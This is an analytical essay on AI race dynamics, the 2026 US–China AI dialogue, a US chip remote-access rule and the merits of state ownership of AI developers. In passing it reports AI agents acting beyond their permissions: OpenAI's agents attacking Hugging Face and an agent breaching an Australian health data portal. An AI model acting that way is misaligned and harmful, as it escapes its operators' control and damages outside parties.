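A small game shows when an agreement could hold. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 10 to a state, that joint restraint is worth 6 to each, and that a disaster such as losing control of the AI costs each of them 90. If p is the chance that a race by one state ends in disaster, the lone racer can expect

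10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p

This falls to 6 when p reaches 4%. If p is lower, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, but if p is higher, a state that trusts its rival does better by holding back.

But restraint may be the wrong response to a rival that races. Suppose losing the race is worth 0 and each state has an equal chance of winning if both enter. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is 5% with one racer and 8% with two, because competition makes both less careful. A state's expected results are then as follows.

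| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 6 | −4.5 |
| State races | 5 | −2.6 |

A state that holds back while its rival races still faces the disaster but has no chance of the prize. Both do best if both hold back, but neither wants to do so alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 66% likely to do the same. If the risks were 10% and 13%, that threshold would drop to about 22%. Assurance that the rival will hold back therefore matters most when the danger is real but modest.

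Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without these numbers. They argue that inspections that are far from perfect could be enough, because states will cooperate on less evidence when the danger is greater. They also describe a case in which racing is rational. If the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, it has a better chance of surviving if it builds. Inspections that cut the risk of China building one to below 10% would reverse the choice.

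Each government's choice depends on how large it believes the risk is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a similar two-country model and finds that states tend to race when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, while cooperation becomes more stable when the risks are larger. In the game above, a government that put the risk at 2% would expect a payoff of 8 from racing alone. Inspections could not hold it to a treaty, because it would prefer to cheat even if it knew its rival was complying.

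A threat of sabotage could deter cheating. If a successful attack left the cheating state with 0, a chance of success above 25% would bring its expected result below 6. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point when they call deterrence a path towards cooperation. Katzke and Futerman think that states which understand the danger would hardly need enforcement, but that requires every government to judge the danger as they do. The game also leaves out the chance that sabotage leads to war, which would itself be a disaster.

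### Half-awake governments

Futerman has since argued that governments that only partly understand superintelligence are the most dangerous. A government that has not noticed superintelligence can still slow AI down for ordinary reasons, such as lost jobs, deepfakes or harm to children. One that fully understands it might accept a treaty or a MAIM arrangement for its own security. He calls the stage in between a "valley of doom", in which officials understand that AI could bring dominance but see China as the threat rather than the AI itself, and so they race.

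The game above shows why this could happen. Officials in the valley see the payoff of 10 for winning but believe the risk of disaster is close to zero. Telling them that AI is powerful makes matters worse unless they also learn that it is hard to control. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" fits this description, though the light regulation he preferred is different from a state-run race to superintelligence.

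Futerman admits that being "awake" covers several things, such as knowing about superintelligence, giving it priority and fearing the right danger. A government may do well on one and badly on another. He also thinks restraint for security reasons is fragile, because officials might start racing again if they came to believe that their own data centres were safe from attack or that China had hidden ones.

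He hopes that an alarming accident could change minds, as long as people blame the AI and not terrorists or a foreign enemy. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met that condition, since OpenAI's agents had acted without permission, yet the US government responded with a voluntary accord. The damage was small, so a worse accident might have more effect.

Gradual progress gives governments time to understand AI, but if Futerman is right, they may understand its military value years before they take its dangers seriously, and that gap would be long enough for a race to start.

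## The US–China talks of 2026 and what state ownership would change

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed that their governments should warn each other about dangerous AI incidents and, according to the American side, that humans should take part in military decisions. By late November there were no working rules for either commitment, and the United States had meanwhile tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. Agreeing to halt the most dangerous work would require much more, including some way for each government to stop private companies from training their models.

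### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Cairo Review says AI governance was on the agenda mainly because of that model. The two governments described the outcome differently. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, meaning criminals and terrorists who threaten both countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in the South China Morning Post (2026), spoke of "constructive exchanges" and a formal dialogue on AI, which committed the two governments only to talk.

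The wider summit had the same problem. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that both leaders wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". But Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. She thought Washington was promoting deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

The AI talks took four months to begin. In July, after news of the plan, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, reports that China described the consultations as candid and constructive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are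 quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

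Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. In November Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

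As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not yet taken place, and public statements did not say who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is uncertain whether that round took place before the end of November. The September session therefore settled little beyond plans for a channel and another meeting.

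### Shenzhen and the plans for Miami

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two countries had still agreed to the incident channel only "in principle".

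The next day Bessent announced a new understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". These limits differ: if an AI-controlled drone chose and attacked a single truck, it would break the first but not the second, because attacking one truck is probably not a major military action.

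The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called for better coordination to keep AI "under human control", but it mentions no specific rule for armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

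Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He also warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike would be involved in the decision but could hardly check the AI's recommendation.

The understanding extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It also resembles Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon refused to accept in February. Anthropic's ban was stricter, and the company could at least have enforced it through a contract. Officials seem to object less to such a limit when two presidents set it than when a supplier does.

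Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or date. VOA also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He may see no contradiction, because a deal between two presidents would give no international body power over either of them. Either president, or a successor, could also easily abandon such a deal.

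Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. AsiaOne's Reuters report suggests that they will have to settle two trade matters there, tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's imports and a trade truce that expires on 10 January. In its account of Shenzhen, China also promised an "action plan" for the relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. With so much trade on the agenda, a detailed AI agreement in Miami looks unlikely.

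Other countries may have even less influence there. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that, according to sources, the US had hollowed out the summit's agenda. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on AI, which would give countries other than the US and China a say. They have good reason to want a pact. Australia said this year that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals, and a channel between the US and China would not oblige anyone to warn Australia.

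### The November chip rule

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. American law already restricted sales of the best AI chips to companies based in China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. The new rule makes a large exception to that advice.

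A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit applies anywhere in the world, to one data centre or to several that share work. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company later, chips already inside it can also need a licence. TPP measures a chip's peak speed:

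TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

That is very little for training a leading model. One of the thresholds in China's October draft on AI exports is 10²⁶ training calculations. A company renting 750 H100s would need more than four years to reach that number, even if the chips ran at full speed without interruption. Matching the largest Chinese training runs so far, which used about a fifth as many calculations, would take about ten months. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power to serve customers, but makes it hard to train their best models on rented American chips without a licence.

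Sending these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The legal basis may be weak. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had lobbied for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The order against Fable 5 raised a similar legal problem in June.

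China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The rule still took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). China could retaliate by restricting mineral exports. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. One economist told Bloomberg that Beijing should hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would destroy the trade truce.

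| | Incident channel | Military understanding | Chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written form | Brief public statements | None | Full regulation |
| What triggers it | Undefined "incidents" | Undefined "major military actions" | Access to more than 12 million TPP |
| Status in late November | Agreed in principle | Announced by one side | In force |
| Who has to act | Both governments | Both governments | Chip suppliers and data centres |

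The United States could act on chips without Chinese consent, which partly explains why the chip rule is so much more precise than the two promises. Pressure of this kind can also lead to a bargain, as it did in the trade war of 2025, when each side hurt the other until both accepted a truce. But a truce over AI would be harder to check than one over gallium, whose shipments customs officers can count, because neither government can yet measure how far a rival's AI research has advanced.

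Washington has also shown little interest in trading the chip limits for Chinese promises on safety. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Cairo Review warns that when American officials justify chip limits as safety measures, Beijing will see safety rules as another way to hold China back.

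### What a government could promise if it owned the developers

A government that owned its AI developers could negotiate as Baruch did over the American atomic plants. It would know what its laboratories were doing, and it could offer to stop a training run and open its data centres to inspectors without a board's approval or a new law.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on a threshold for warning each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger for a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental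 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Suppose OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face. Beijing might have asked Washington about it on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the real attack. American officials could honestly have replied that they knew nothing, because OpenAI did not trace the attack to its agents until 20 July. Chinese officials might have spent those four days wondering whether the US government was lying. The White House accord would not solve this problem because it requires no reports to the government.

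But a reporting law could provide the same information, and a government can admit inspectors to private property. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants. A 1998 US law lets them into American plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the November chip rule, handles these inspections for American companies. Inspecting AI companies without exposing their secrets would be harder, but state ownership would not remove that difficulty, since governments guard their secrets too.

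Ownership might not give a rival a single negotiating partner either. The Commerce Department issued the November chip rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. WilmerHale interprets that unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent wanted a tougher line. Bessent also leads the talks with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the Treasury was both negotiating with Beijing and writing rules against it.

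A government that owned an AI company could also restart work as easily as it stopped it. A president who ran a national project could promise Xi a pause and secretly end it days later. If Congress had ordered private companies to pause, the president would need Congress to change the law to end the pause, and the companies' lawyers and staff would probably notice any exception. A rival has more reason to trust a promise that is hard to reverse, so the legal power to stop a company may be more useful in a negotiation than owning it. A small shareholding, like the 5% that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government, provides neither that power nor control of the company.

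### How a rival would read a takeover

Each government already overestimates how far the other has turned AI companies into military projects. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the company's engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington would not let private values limit its use of AI. Many American analysts make a similar assumption about China's developers. According to the essay, both readings are incomplete, and this misreading is the biggest danger.

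An actual takeover would make such suspicions much more reasonable. The essay lists several things Beijing already sees as signs of an American weapons project, including a former NSA director on OpenAI's board and company leaders who compare AI to nuclear weapons. It also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. If Washington seized AI laboratories for safety reasons, it would struggle to convince China of that. Beijing might take over its own AI developers in response, and a single national project would be an obvious target for the sabotage that MAIM's supporters describe.

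State projects also tend to be secret, which makes accidents harder to learn about. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear plant, so its officials knew about the danger but also had a reason to hide it. They did not announce the explosion of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after Swedish workers had detected the fallout. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires early warning of such accidents.

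Private companies hide accidents too, but other companies can expose them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within days, and Chinese specialists could read the detailed accounts that OpenAI and METR published in August. If a national laboratory had attacked a government network, the investigation would probably have been classified. The Cairo Review already objects to the US government's classified testing of new models, because the United States and China need shared knowledge of when AI is close to improving itself.

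State ownership might also weaken commercial ties. A company with customers in many countries has a reason to argue for restraint because it loses money when governments cut off trade. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, publicly rejected the comparison between AI chips and atomic bombs. He had chips to sell in China, which doesn't make his argument wrong, but a state laboratory would have no such commercial reason to make it.

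In AI, however, these ties are already weak. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a licence, and Trump said he would accept selling China no chips at all. Losing ties with other countries would matter more. The Cairo Review predicts that foreign governments and companies will turn to Chinese open models if Washington can suddenly cut off American ones, as it did with Fable 5. Full state ownership would give them even more reason to switch.

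### One veto or two

Bostrom has compared a government-run AGI project with private companies working under government regulation. He argues that private development under regulation allows two potential vetoes of a dangerous system, because the company can decide that the system is too risky to build or release, and the government can forbid it. A project like the Manhattan Project has only one veto, because the same government is both developer and regulator. He thought a second veto might also help prevent a seizure of power, though he considered that issue complicated.

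Suppose a government would stop a dangerous system 70% of the time and a company 60% of the time. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one stops it is

1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 88%

In practice their judgements are not independent. If both fear losing to China, both may approve a system that neither would have accepted otherwise, so the second veto adds much less protection.

The government and the AI companies each used their veto effectively in 2026. In June the government stopped Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged safe to release. In September OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models, and Anthropic later delayed a training run, although the government had not ordered either to do so. The June example is weaker because the flaw in Fable 5 was apparently minor. But under a national project, the September decisions would have depended on the government's judgement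 at a time when Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

Letting either the company or the government halt work is useful for an agreement to stop something. It is less useful when an agreement requires action, such as admitting inspectors or sharing test results, because a reluctant company can cause delays unless its government has the power to overrule it. A treaty on AI would probably contain both kinds of promise. A law that let officials stop dangerous work and order inspections, while leaving companies free to stop on their own, would suit such a treaty better than state ownership.

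### Where the 2026 talks stalled

Private ownership does not seem to have been the main obstacle in the 2026 talks. Amodei asked for coordination with China, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested an international body, potentially including China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The governments left the triggers for the incident channel undefined and imposed or threatened new trade restrictions. Owning the companies would not have made Trump or Xi more willing to accept limits.

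The military understanding is the best evidence that state ownership would make agreement easier. Both governments already command their armed forces, and the most specific limit they agreed on is a military one. The incident channel, which depends partly on information from private companies, has made less progress. But the military promises were also easy to make, because neither side has to show that it is keeping them.

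The evidence from 2026 therefore leans only weakly against state ownership. Neither government owned a leading developer outright, so there is no state-run project to compare with the private ones. Neither government offered to halt any AI work, which is when an owner's power to stop a project would have mattered most. A reporting law would have helped in the talks, and Washington could pass one without buying shares in any developer.
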